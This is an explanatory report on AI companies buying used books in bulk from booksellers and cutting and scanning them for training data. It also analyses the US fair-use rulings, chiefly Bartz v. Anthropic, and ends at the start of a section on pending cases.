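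Some single orders were larger still. A Galway bookshop received one for 5,000 titles, and Berlin booksellers have had orders worth €10,000 to €50,000, according to The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026). But reporters covering these orders are likely to interview the sellers who received them. Antiquarian Book Shop in Washington's Georgetown district told Washingtonian that it had received no unusual orders, and Jarndyce, an antiquarian dealer in London, told Bright that its only unusual order was for one of its own old printed catalogues. Nobody has published figures for the trade as a whole.

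Published accounts of the rise in DuPont's orders give different starting points, probably because they cover different sales channels. Edwards, writing for the New York news site Hell Gate in August, counts only orders through Alibris and reports that DuPont went from one or two a month to as many as 60 a day. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a *New York Times* report of 3 December, describes a rise from about three orders a day to dozens. The *Times* figure is for DuPont's own website. The peak figures are compatible, since "dozens" could mean 60.

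Sixty orders a day must have been a peak, or close to one. Alibris took 20% of the sales, so DuPont's $38,000 came from about $47,500 in sales. At sixty orders every day for two months, the average price would be about $13, which is very low for scarce academic titles. The orders had stopped by the time Edwards wrote. According to the *Times* report, they arrived after DuPont had closed her physical shop, when software changes were overwhelming her online one.

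According to that report, booksellers in several countries were still receiving mass orders in early December 2026, often from buyers they could not identify. They still only suspected that AI companies were responsible.

### ISBNdb, Zoom Books and 2077AI

Journalists and booksellers have named three organisations as possible links between the shops and the AI companies. No published evidence shows that any of them has supplied Amazon.

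ISBNdb sells data about books to shops, libraries and reading apps. In July 2026 its website also offered to find printed books for AI developers, in orders of 1,000 to one million, and warned these clients that "the optics problem is real", as 404 Media reported. Nine days after that report, ISBNdb deleted the pages. The company called them "a test of market interest" and said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book for any purpose, according to 404 Media.

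Reece (2026), an ISBNdb customer writing in *404 Media on book scanning*, could not find the quoted offer on the company's website and at first doubted the story. The Internet Archive's saved copies showed that the offer had been there a few weeks earlier. So ISBNdb did advertise the service, but there is no sign that anyone used it. The company could still be useful to a bulk buyer without handling any books, because it normally sells lists of ISBNs.

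The evidence against Zoom Books, a Canadian company that describes itself as a book recycler, is stronger in one respect, because the company has bought the books. Steiner found several online discussions in which sellers reported sudden runs of orders from Zoom Books in 2026, on AbeBooks and Alibris as well as Amazon. One seller said that Zoom Books and another buyer, CollegeBooksDirect, together made up more than half of all sales. In Australia, the bookseller Delfina Manor received three boxes from Zoom Books in May and asked the company to stop, according to The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI*.

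Zoom Books has repeatedly denied the accusation. In May it told Somers (2026), in *Zoom Books Responds To Accusations of Selling Books For AI Scraping*, that a Spanish news report linking its purchases to AI was "categorically false". It later said it resells books intact, does not digitise them, and recycles only those it cannot find a home for. But The Next Web reports that Zoom Books would not say whether it sells intact books to AI companies that then scan them, because its contracts require confidentiality. Its denials therefore do not rule out scanning by its customers. Anthropic says it has never bought from Zoom Books, and Amazon has not publicly said whether it has.

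Like Zoom Books, Tobin's forwarding agent was in Canada and kept its client's identity secret. Tobin did not name the agent, and these similarities are not enough to identify it as Zoom Books.

Unlike the anonymous buyers, 2077AI gave its name. In summer 2026 it emailed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem in the Netherlands, to ask for a quote on a large order. De Vries gave the email and its attached spreadsheet to Sataua (2026), who reported on them for Fortune in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*. The spreadsheet listed 3,001 titles, most published in 2020 and 2021, from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. In the email, 2077AI asked for the cost of shipping to China and gave no reason for wanting the books.

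According to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), 2077AI presents itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore that builds open datasets. AI is therefore a likely reason for the request, but the foundation did not answer Fortune's questions and has neither confirmed nor denied this. De Vries and several other Dutch antiquarian dealers who received the same email took it for spam, and none of them is known to have sold 2077AI anything. The sender probably did not choose the recipients carefully, since dealers in old and expensive books are unlikely to stock recent academic titles in bulk. The Chinese delivery address gives no reason to suspect Amazon.

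Trifinity, where the AirTag stopped in Kenosha, is the company with the clearest link to Amazon, but the tag does not show who hired Trifinity or whether Trifinity knew what would happen to the book.

### Whether to sell

The orders were hard for a struggling shop to refuse. DuPont had a bad year in 2025, and the money from the orders let her keep two assistants. She asked Edwards whether she should have told them they would lose their jobs over unwanted books she had been unable to sell. She said she might do the same again and felt terrible admitting it. Harper also said the orders had kept his business afloat.

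Many sellers found the decision easier because the books were unlikely to sell otherwise. One told Brown that 80% of the books sold to the bulk buyers had been online for 15 or 20 years and would almost certainly have gone in the rubbish or to a charity. A seller in South Africa would otherwise have had to dump volumes of Afrikaans poetry, apartheid history and obscure local history. Floreani had considered taking some of his books to a recycling centre. He has little objection to the trade so long as the buyers recycle the paper and respect copyright.

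Sellers who refuse these orders also risk losing access to the sites they sell on. Amazon, Biblio, Alibris and eBay all rate sellers on how reliably they fill orders, according to Harper, and cut off those whose ratings fall too low. "I can't think about it morally or ethically," he told Washingtonian. One Amazon seller quoted by Steiner cancelled a single order from Zoom Books, and the account's cancellation rate rose from zero to 8.55%. Amazon threatens to close accounts above 2.5%, so a shop with fewer than 40 orders in the measured period would exceed the limit by cancelling one. Harper said that cancelling two books out of 100 would get him cut off. That may be too pessimistic, since 2% is just under Amazon's limit, but it would leave him little room for another mistake.

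A few sellers refused the orders anyway. 1News' *Wellington second-hand bookstore’s mysterious orders* (2026) reports that a second-hand bookseller in Wellington, New Zealand, cancelled every suspicious order, including ten that arrived in one day for a total of 180 books. The seller saw the job as keeping books in the world. One of Brown's colleagues also cancelled orders, took what they called "a massive hit" to their rating, and said the orders were not bookselling.

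Brown asked other booksellers and found that most were looking for a compromise in which they would sell ordinary copies but hold back anything more valuable as an object than as a text. His survey was informal, so it does not establish how common each view is, but sellers elsewhere have described the same compromise. Nick Dawes, who has about 500,000 books in Australia, told reporters he would happily sell in bulk but would rather not send off the only known copy of a book. Second Story Books now checks every title in a large order, and by August it had found none it needed to withhold.

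Checking titles one by one is practical for a shop that receives a few large orders, but much less so for one that receives 60 small orders a day. It also goes against the habits of the trade. Susan Benne, head of the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, told Washingtonian there was no precedent for booksellers monitoring their buyers, and they do not normally ask what a customer will do with a book.

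Some sellers are uneasy about more than the destruction of the books. Allan Stypeck, who owns Second Story, was negotiating to sell directly to one of the bulk buyers when he told the *Journal* that the books probably had a purpose "totally contradictory to the longevity of my business". Tobin was glad to sell titles that even charity shops had turned down, and agreed that scanning them was better than sending them to landfill, but he also called the trade a "giant mill grinding up knowledge".

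Brown himself had to decide whether to fill an order for *Futuria Fantasia*, a collection of the magazine Ray Bradbury produced as a teenager. The copy was listed at only $90, but Bradbury had inscribed it, and Brown had known its late owner. He asked another dealer to send an unsigned copy instead.

That solution does not work for a book with no spare copies. One bookseller told Brown about an order for an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism, a strand of Mexican American feminist politics, and Brown did not know whether the bookseller should fill it. If she kept the book, a future reader might find it, but AI models would remain weighted towards the mainstream views that fill their training data. If she sold it, at least one model might be trained on it, but the book would probably be destroyed.

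## How the books are cut, scanned and discarded

The worker whom 404 Media interviewed in August 2026 gave the only public step-by-step account of how VGT3 handles its books, and had only heard about some of the steps from colleagues. Amazon has not described the process, so the best guide to what probably happens to the scans is the court record of Anthropic's Project Panama.

### From the truck to the blade

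Trucks deliver the books to a loading dock near the unboxing stations. Staff hold each delivery there, then bring the boxes to the stations. The worker moved the books into small plastic bins called totes and stacked the totes until they filled a pallet. Colleagues then wheeled the pallet to an area that the worker thought was called receiving.

When the worker's team started, many of the books were brand new. Others were used and looked as if a library had cleared them out. The used books tended to arrive loose in gaylords, large open cardboard boxes that Amazon staff call shuttles. Some boxes came from London. The worker mentioned many books "from the University of London", which could mean books the university published or old copies from its libraries. The stapled papers for the British Parliament mentioned the Queen, so they must predate Elizabeth II's death in September 2022.

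The pallets of sealed Japanese books probably did not come from small second-hand shops filling orders for single copies, and libraries usually clear their shelves in bulk. The anonymous orders that booksellers noticed may therefore account for only part of what VGT3 receives, and nobody has published a figure for their share.

The worker had only heard about the barcode check in receiving. Online, other employees also mentioned barcode scanning, but the claim that it was meant to weed out duplicates and unwanted books is hearsay.

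A barcode check would miss many duplicates. The hardback and paperback of a novel have different ISBNs even if the text is identical, so a system that compares ISBNs would accept both. Books from before the 1980s seldom have a barcode, and the worker did not say how staff check those.

One day the worker's own team had to throw duplicates and other unwanted books into separate shuttles, six or seven feet tall, which the team called "the trash". The worker saw the rejected books but was only told that Amazon returned them to the vendors. Staff tossed the books in without stacking them, which would bend and tear many of them. This supports the worker's doubts about the returns, although a vendor might accept damaged books for credit. No one has reported seeing a box of rejected books leave the building or be cut.

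The worker saw books being cut at small workstations, each with one operator. The operator slides a book under a protective cover, takes both hands away and presses a button, and a blade slices off the spine. Staff then put the loose pages on carts like the ones librarians use for shelving, with pieces of cardboard between the stacks. The worker guessed that the cardboard separates one book from the next.

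### The scanners and what they could handle

The worker estimated that VGT3 had at least 20 scanners, maybe 25, and compared them to machines that count cash. Each one flips through a stack of loose sheets very quickly while the page images run across a screen. Staff then throw the sheets into another shuttle. The worker looked inside one of these shuttles and saw paper from different books mixed together, with no way to reassemble any book.

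The worker did not say where the full shuttles go. Their contents are probably recycled, since one bookseller's tracker travelled on from Las Vegas to what appears to be a recycled-paper plant in Mexico.

The number of scanners gives a rough estimate of the site's capacity. Nobody has identified the make or model, so there is no manufacturer's rating to use. If each scanner could handle 200 pages a minute, counting each printed side as a page, 25 scanners could handle 300,000 pages an hour, or 1,000 books of 300 pages. The table gives the maximum for longer periods.

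| Time spent scanning | Ceiling with 20 scanners | Ceiling with 25 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 800 books | 1,000 books |
| One eight-hour shift | 6,400 books | 8,000 books |
| 250 eight-hour shifts | 1.6 million books | 2 million books |
| Day and night for a year | 7.0 million books | 8.8 million books |

These figures assume that every scanner runs constantly, and Amazon has not published its actual output. At 200 pages a minute, a scanner would finish a 300-page book in 90 seconds. If the operator needed another 90 seconds to load the next book, clear jams and check the images, output would fall by half. If each cutting machine handled two books a minute, the site would need nine of them to keep 25 scanners running constantly. The worker did not say how many cutting machines the site has, but described it as "a mess" where the process changed every day.

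The assumed speed could also be too low, because manufacturers often rate scanners by the sheet, and a sheet has two sides. At 200 sheets a minute, every figure in the table would double.

Even at a quarter of the maximum rate, 25 scanners would finish the 1,000 books in the tracked order in four hours. The site would need about 500 orders of that size a year to keep one daily shift busy. Unless most of the scanners sit idle, the tracked order was a very small part of what VGT3 handles.

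### From page images to training text

Language models usually learn from text, so software first has to convert the scanned page images into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software straightens each image, separates the print from the background, finds the lines and columns, and identifies the letters. Nobody has described how Amazon handles this stage. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup wrote that each of Anthropic's printed books became a PDF file containing page images and machine-readable text. Anthropic also had the front and back covers of softcover books scanned, and made its own catalogue of the books.

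Some errors happen during cutting and scanning, before software processes the pages. If a scanner pulls in two sheets at once, it captures only their outer sides, and the two facing pages between them are missing from the file. Many production scanners have sensors to detect this. A blade that cuts too far from the spine can also take letters off the inner edge of every page. Once the sheets are in a shuttle with thousands of others, nobody can go back to them for the missing text.

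Errors in character recognition are easier to repair, because a company that keeps the images can run better software on them later. Typical errors include reading "rn" as "m", joining two columns of text, and inserting a footnote in the middle of a sentence. Faded print and tables cause more trouble than clean modern text. Many Japanese books are also difficult because their text runs vertically and they open from the opposite side to English books. Staff who scanned them like English books could end up with the pages in reverse order.

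According to Alsup, Anthropic's engineers browsed the digital library by language, subject and author, then copied the books they thought best for training. They removed running headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text from the copies, and could delete a book that appeared twice. Duplicates were common in the company's earlier collections of pirated books, which included five copies of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, one of the authors who sued.

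Cleaning the text can also introduce errors. A rule that deletes repeated lines may remove the refrain of a poem, and a program that looks for near-identical books may discard a revised edition and its corrections. Obscure technical manuals are especially at risk because successive editions often differ only in details that matter to their users.

The last step before training is to turn the text into tokens, each represented by a number. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Anthropic said it also randomised some sequences, mainly to keep the model from memorising parts of the text. It told the court that books were a small part of its training data compared with web text and computer code.

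### Why companies cut books instead of photographing them

Books can be scanned on a very large scale without being cut. Google has digitised more than 40 million books in over 500 languages without destroying them, according to Washington Monthly (2026). It largely used a patented non-destructive process, according to AI Central's *Why Anthropic Burned the Books*. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has also developed ways to scan books and keep them intact (Dataconomy, 2025). But Google was copying the collections of university libraries, which wanted their books back, whereas Amazon and Anthropic bought their books and were free to destroy them.

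Figures comparing the two methods on the same books are hard to find, but the difference in speed can be roughly estimated. If an operator turns a page every five seconds and photographs both facing pages, they capture 24 pages a minute, so a 300-page book takes 12.5 minutes. If cutting the same book takes 30 seconds and the scanner handles 200 pages a minute, the whole job takes two minutes.

At a wage of $20 an hour, the labour would cost about $4.17 for photographing the book and $0.67 for cutting and scanning it. Cutting would therefore save $3.50 a book, or $7 million over two million books, before the cost of the machines. These numbers are illustrative, and a robot that turned pages faster than a person would narrow the gap.

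The saving is small compared with the price of many of the books, though. Jessica DuPont's bulk orders in New York State averaged at least $13 a book. A buyer that kept its books intact could recover some of that money by reselling them, but many of these titles had already gone unsold for 15 or 20 years, and storing, listing and posting them would cost more than most would fetch. Cutting therefore makes economic sense for ordinary obscure books. It makes much less sense for a copy worth $90 or $150, like two that the bulk buyers ordered from Scott Brown in Oregon, because the resale value would easily cover a few extra minutes of labour. To recover that money, a company would need someone to pick out the valuable copies, and an operation built for speed may not have anyone doing that.

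Cutting also usually gives better images of modern books. Loose sheets lie flat, so the lines stay straight up to the inner margin. In a bound book, the page curves towards the spine and distorts the print, and correcting this takes special equipment or software. Photography is safer for old books, regardless of their value, because a sheet feeder can tear brittle paper and cannot handle fold-out maps.

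Writers disagree about how much choice Anthropic had in cutting up its books. Washington Monthly argues that the company did so because this was the fastest and cheapest method, while AI Central says it was "forced" to. Speed and cost are the more likely explanation, since Anthropic had hired a senior member of Google's book-scanning project and must have known of other methods. But Washington Monthly's main evidence, that Anthropic let licensing talks with publishers lapse, helps explain why it bought printed books and has little bearing on why it cut them up. Discarding the paper also helped Anthropic in court, because each scan replaced a printed copy instead of adding another.

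### Project Panama

Anthropic's internal documents reveal far more about this method than anything made public about Amazon. In a 2024 planning document, the company described Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The document became widely known in January 2026, when the *Washington Post* reported on the court files. Newsroom Panama's *Anthropic’s Secret Operation to Buy, Scan, and Destroy Books* puts those files at more than 4,000 pages.

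Anthropic estimated that there are about 130 million different books in the world, according to *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026). A site with 25 scanners, together processing an assumed maximum of 1,000 books an hour, would need almost 15 years of continuous work to scan them all. Scanning "all the books in the world" would therefore have taken many sites or many years, and Anthropic scanned only a small part of them.

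The project began as a way to replace pirated books. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections. According to internal messages quoted by Alsup, it later became "not so gung ho about" training on them for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain the books another way. Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences that spring but did not pursue the licences further. The team instead asked distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk for a "research library".

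#### Suppliers and contractors

Like Brown, Newsroom Panama names Better World Books and World of Books as suppliers. Some of the evidence is in document titles in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín's ruling on what the parties could keep secret. One document is a list of the remaining "BWB" inventory, presumably Better World Books. Another is an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, which suggests Anthropic was looking beyond English-language dealers but does not prove that it bought anything.

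Anthropic's contractors did the cutting and scanning. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* describes a plan to remove the bindings neatly with a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" and then run the pages through "high speed, high quality, production level scanners". A recycling company would collect the paper. The wording sounds like a contractor advertising its services, so the actual work may not always have matched it, but the steps are much the same as those the worker saw at VGT3.

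The sealing order also lists a book-scanning proposal involving a company called Datamation, but it does not show that Anthropic accepted the proposal or that Datamation was the only contractor. The main difference between the two companies' operations is that Amazon does the work in its own building, VGT3, while Anthropic used contractors. Amazon fitted out the warehouse with at least 20 scanners, which suggests it expected to need them for some time, whereas Anthropic could stop paying its contractors when a job ended.

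#### How many books, and at what cost

A scanning proposal in the court files set a target of 500,000 to two million books in six months, according to Literary Hub's account of the *Post*'s coverage. Under the assumptions used above for VGT3, scanning two million would require 25 scanners running at full speed for two shifts every working day, which would be ambitious but feasible for a large contractor.

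The exact total is secret, but Alsup found that Anthropic had acquired and scanned "millions" of books. Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic black out the numerals in several of the documents she ordered released, but not the units written in words, so a reader might learn that a figure was in the millions but not how many. She also let the company hide detailed volumes and prices for individual sources, partly to protect other businesses' confidential information. She reasoned that the scale of the project mattered to the case, while exact figures could help competitors.

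Alsup put the spending on printed books at "many millions of dollars". During a dispute over evidence in June 2025, Anthropic said that buying and scanning the books for the whole dataset had cost tens of millions. *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright lawsuits, quotes the company describing the dataset as "available to no other AI company in the world". Neither spending figure is precise enough to give a reliable cost per book.

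The project's cost is separate from the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic reached with authors. The two often appear together, as in *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026), a Euronews article about the scanning with a photo caption about the payment. The settlement compensated authors for the pirated books, not for the copies that Anthropic bought and cut up.

#### Why Anthropic kept it secret

Landymore takes the line about not wanting the project known as proof that Anthropic expected public disgust. That expectation probably explains part of the secrecy. Literary Hub reports that some people inside the company were uneasy about the project, and the sealing order lists an email about "PR risk". But the email's title alone does not show whether it was about the scanning or the piracy, and the quoted line does not explain the secrecy.

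Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Its lawyers fought to protect the dataset because no competitor had it, and a rival that learned of the project could have started buying the same books and pushed up their prices. Amazon would have the same reasons to say little about VGT3.

#### What happened to the scans

Anthropic treated the scans as a permanent library and planned to "store everything forever", including books it had decided not to use for training. Its staff discussed accounting for the books as a capital asset. Engineers built tools to search the collection and tested how different selections affected a model. In a passage that Martínez-Olguín ordered unsealed, the authors' lawyers referred to evidence that maths and science books improve a model's coding and that fiction improves its prose. In the Norwegian study, fiction seemed to make models worse at tasks such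 as translation and answering factual questions.

Anthropic used only part of its library for training. Alsup gives the example of two language models trained on different selections from the scanned books, each a fraction of the total. Some of the books that Anthropic's contractors cut up may therefore never have been used to train a model. The paper was recycled, but the company could still use the scans later.

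## Why US copyright law permits it

A company that trains a model on a printed book copies the text when it scans the pages into a file, then copies that file many times during training. Under US law, each step infringes copyright unless the author has agreed to it or an exception applies. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that an exception covered both steps for the books Anthropic had bought. No court has ruled on Amazon's scanning, so Alsup's decision is the closest guide to whether it is lawful.

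US copyright has expired on books published before 1931, so anyone may copy them. But the bulk orders consisted mostly of books from the 1970s onwards, and going out of print does not shorten a book's copyright.

### What a buyer may do with a book

Someone who buys a book owns the physical copy but not the copyright in its text. Under section 109 of the Copyright Act, known as the first sale rule, the owner of a lawfully made copy may resell it, lend it, give it away or discard it without permission. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the rule also covers copies printed abroad, including those a US company imports.

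The same rule means that authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, because the publisher pays a royalty only when a copy first sells. None of the $38,000 that Jessica DuPont made from her bulk orders went to the people who wrote the books. The new books that the VGT3 worker unboxed may have earned their authors an ordinary royalty.

Authors cannot use US copyright law to stop the cutting either. The law gives some painters and sculptors a right to prevent the destruction of their work, but it expressly excludes books from that right.

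Keith Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders and strongly opposes the scanning. Yet in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction* (2026), he accepts that the first sale rule allows AI companies to destroy books they have lawfully bought. He points out that the rule covers only what an owner does with the physical copy. Scanning a book makes a new copy, so a company that does it needs another defence.

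### Fair use and the case against Anthropic

That defence is fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges decide it case by case, and section 107 of the Copyright Act tells them to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing
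- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

On the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original. The factors have no fixed weights, and whoever claims fair use has to prove it.

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had copied their books from pirate collections and later bought and scanned printed copies under Project Panama. Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to rule on fair use before any trial, so he had to interpret disputed evidence in the authors' favour. He ruled on 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

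Anthropic said all its copying had a single purpose, training. The authors said it had at least two, because Anthropic was also building a permanent library. Alsup agreed with the authors on this and judged the library separately from the training. He also separated the library books Anthropic had bought from those it had pirated. The table gives his finding on each factor, for or against fair use.

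| Factor | Scans of bought books | Copies used in training | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Slightly against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | Neutral | For | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Scanning the books that Anthropic had bought

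Anthropic wanted Judge Alsup to treat scanning as a step in training, so that the same justification would cover both. He refused because Anthropic kept every scan, whether or not it ever trained a model on it. He accepted the narrower justification that Anthropic had bought each printed copy, could have kept it permanently, and had replaced it with a file that was smaller and easier to search. Neither change altered what the author had created.

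The destruction of the paper books mattered to this argument. Authors have the exclusive right to make copies of their work, but Alsup wrote that each scan "replaced" the book Anthropic had discarded, so there were no more copies than before.

Alsup compared Anthropic's scanning with three older cases. In 1992 a judge ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, but suggested that copying them onto microfilm to save space might have been acceptable. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch later. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan library books to make them searchable. In each case the number of copies went up by at least one, and Alsup thought Anthropic's position was stronger because it had added none. He contrasted Anthropic with Napster, the file-sharing service whose users made millions of extra copies of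 songs for strangers.

The authors objected that they might have charged Anthropic more for a digital copy than for a printed one. Alsup assumed that they were right, and that Anthropic would have bought e-books from them if it couldn't buy used copies. He still held that the loss did not count, because copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors also seem to have worried that a file could leak more easily than a book. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic meant to share its library or could not keep it secure.

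Nobody has established the equivalent facts about Amazon. If it keeps one scan of each book for use inside the company and recycles the paper, its legal position is much like Anthropic's. If it sold e-books or reprints made from the scans, it would be distributing new copies, and Alsup's reasoning would not protect it. The legality of some internal uses is also uncertain. Anthropic's engineers made copies from the library for purposes other than training, and Alsup declined to approve these because the company gave him too little information. Amazon's one public statement is vague enough to cover such uses.

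### Training a model on the scans

Alsup had fewer doubts about training, which he called "quintessentially transformative". He compared a language model to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody expects them to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their writing.

This part of the decision depends on what users of the model see. The authors argued that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, and Alsup assumed this was true. Anthropic still won, because separate software filtered the models' output and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. If users had received such copies, Alsup wrote, the authors "would have a different case". A developer whose chatbot outputs long passages from a scanned novel could not rely on his ruling.

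Copying a whole work normally counts against fair use. But Alsup held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, even though he accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on none. Because training a model takes billions of words, he found that using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

The authors argued that AI training would harm their market because models would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed that they would, but replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result. The authors also said that they were losing a market in licences for AI training. He accepted that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. This is the most valuable part of the ruling for a company with Amazon's resources because, if it is right, a developer that pays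 $13 for a second-hand book owes the author nothing more for training on it.

### The pirated copies and the settlement

Anthropic lost on the pirated books, despite arguing that the later training excused the downloads. Alsup answered that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". Each download replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought, and the company kept the files even after deciding not to train on them. He doubted that training could ever excuse piracy, even if a company deleted the files immediately afterwards, but he did not need to decide this. Buying the same title later would not remove the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

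The judge ordered a trial on the pirated copies. In July 2025 he allowed the case to proceed as a class action for authors whose books came from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). Anthropic then faced claims over hundreds of thousands of books, and the law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully. That September, the two sides announced a $1.5 billion settlement.

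The settlement covered only pirated books, about 480,000 titles, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Some authors thought the sum too small. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that John Carreyrou, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, left the settlement and, in December 2025, joined other writers in suing six AI companies, which did not include Amazon.

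Anthropic paid roughly 230 times as much for each pirated title as a used copy would have cost at DuPont's average of about $13 a book. Together, the ruling and the settlement gave AI companies a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, which fits the surge in demand that Scott Brown noticed just after Alsup ruled.

### Whether companies have to destroy the books

Many accounts go further and suggest that the ruling forces companies to destroy the books they scan. beSpacific's *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica saying that the scanning was fair use "only because" Anthropic had bought the books, destroyed them and kept the files to itself. A reader could easily take this as a list of legal requirements.

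In his overall assessment, Alsup found the scans to be fair use because Anthropic had destroyed the printed copies and had not shared the digital ones. He did not say whether the scans would still have been fair use if Anthropic had kept the printed copies, and his order does not require anyone to destroy books.

The order also contains evidence against the stricter reading. Alsup described Anthropic's scanning as "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in the Texaco, Google and television cases, although the originals survived in those cases. If an extra copy ruled out fair use, Google would have lost. Kupferschmid, who is on the opposite side of the argument, also notes that neither Google nor HathiTrust, a digital archive run by university libraries, destroyed any books.

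A company that kept its cut pages in a warehouse would therefore lose one good argument, that it had scanned the book to replace it with a file and save space. It could still argue that scanning made the text searchable, that it had paid for its copy, and that nobody outside the company could read the file. A company that scanned books only for training, and deleted the files afterwards, might not need the replacement argument. It could argue that the scan was a necessary step in a fair use. That argument failed for Anthropic because it kept a general library.

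Donating or reselling the books would carry more legal risk than destroying them. The company and the new owner would each have a copy, but the publisher would have been paid for only one, as when someone copies a CD to a computer and then sells the disc. If the recipient would otherwise have bought the book, the author loses a sale, which matters under the fourth factor. For an out-of-print manual that loss is close to zero, since no publisher is selling new copies. The company would have a reasonable defence, but Alsup did not have to decide this question.

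The law firm Ropes & Gray told developers in *From Books to Bots* (2025) that destructive scanning was "a key consideration" in the decision. A cautious company would conclude that it is safest to do exactly what Anthropic did. Keeping millions of loose pages costs money, brings no commercial benefit, and would give an opponent something to argue about in court.

Kupferschmid blames the ruling for the spread of the practice. The timing allows for that, but Anthropic started cutting up books before Alsup ruled. Its lawyers may have foreseen the argument, but cutting was also faster and cheaper. The ruling probably did much more to make companies buy books than to make them destroy the ones they bought. A judge or legislature could remove the remaining legal incentive to destroy books by stating that a company may keep or donate the originals without weakening its defence.

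### How strong the ruling is

Alsup was a trial judge, so his decision binds nobody outside the case, and other trial judges, even in his own court, may disagree with him. The case settled before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, could review his reasoning. Amazon is based in Seattle and scans its books in Las Vegas, both within the Ninth Circuit's territory. A ruling by that court on another company's scanning would therefore bind the judges most likely to hear a case against Amazon.

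Kupferschmid argues that Alsup ignored earlier decisions. His best examples are two cases that defendants lost in the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York. ReDigi ran a marketplace for second-hand music files and deleted the seller's file as it created the buyer's, so the number of copies stayed the same. The Internet Archive bought and scanned printed books, kept the originals in storage and lent out the scans. These cases show that matching each digital copy to a purchased one does not guarantee fair use. But ReDigi and the Internet Archive both supplied copies to the public, in competition with record companies and publishers, while Anthropic did not supply its copies to anyone, which was central to Alsup's decision.

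#### *Kadrey v. Meta*

The sharpest judicial criticism of the ruling came two days later from Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case in which authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models, he wrote that Alsup had brushed aside the harm that AI can do to the market for books. He said teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building a product that could generate enormous numbers of competing works.

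Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had not produced the evidence to prove such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the rulings so far, describes his position as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of poor lawyering on the other side. The two judges reached the same result but disagreed about how future cases should be decided.

Lawyers call Chhabria's theory market dilution. It would threaten Amazon's training more than its scanning, and it would apply to some books more than others. A model that can write passable thrillers may well take sales from thriller writers, but a forgotten software manual seems much less likely to lose sales.

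#### The first appeal

The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and neighbouring states, became the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use when it decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. Ross had built a legal search tool to rival Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's copying was not fair use (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

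Rights holders see the decision as a warning to the whole industry, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text, which Alsup had already given as a reason to distinguish the lower court's ruling from Anthropic's case. The decision also does not bind the Ninth Circuit. It would matter more to Amazon if the Supreme Court took the case, and Ross reportedly intends to ask it to (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

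#### Cases still to come

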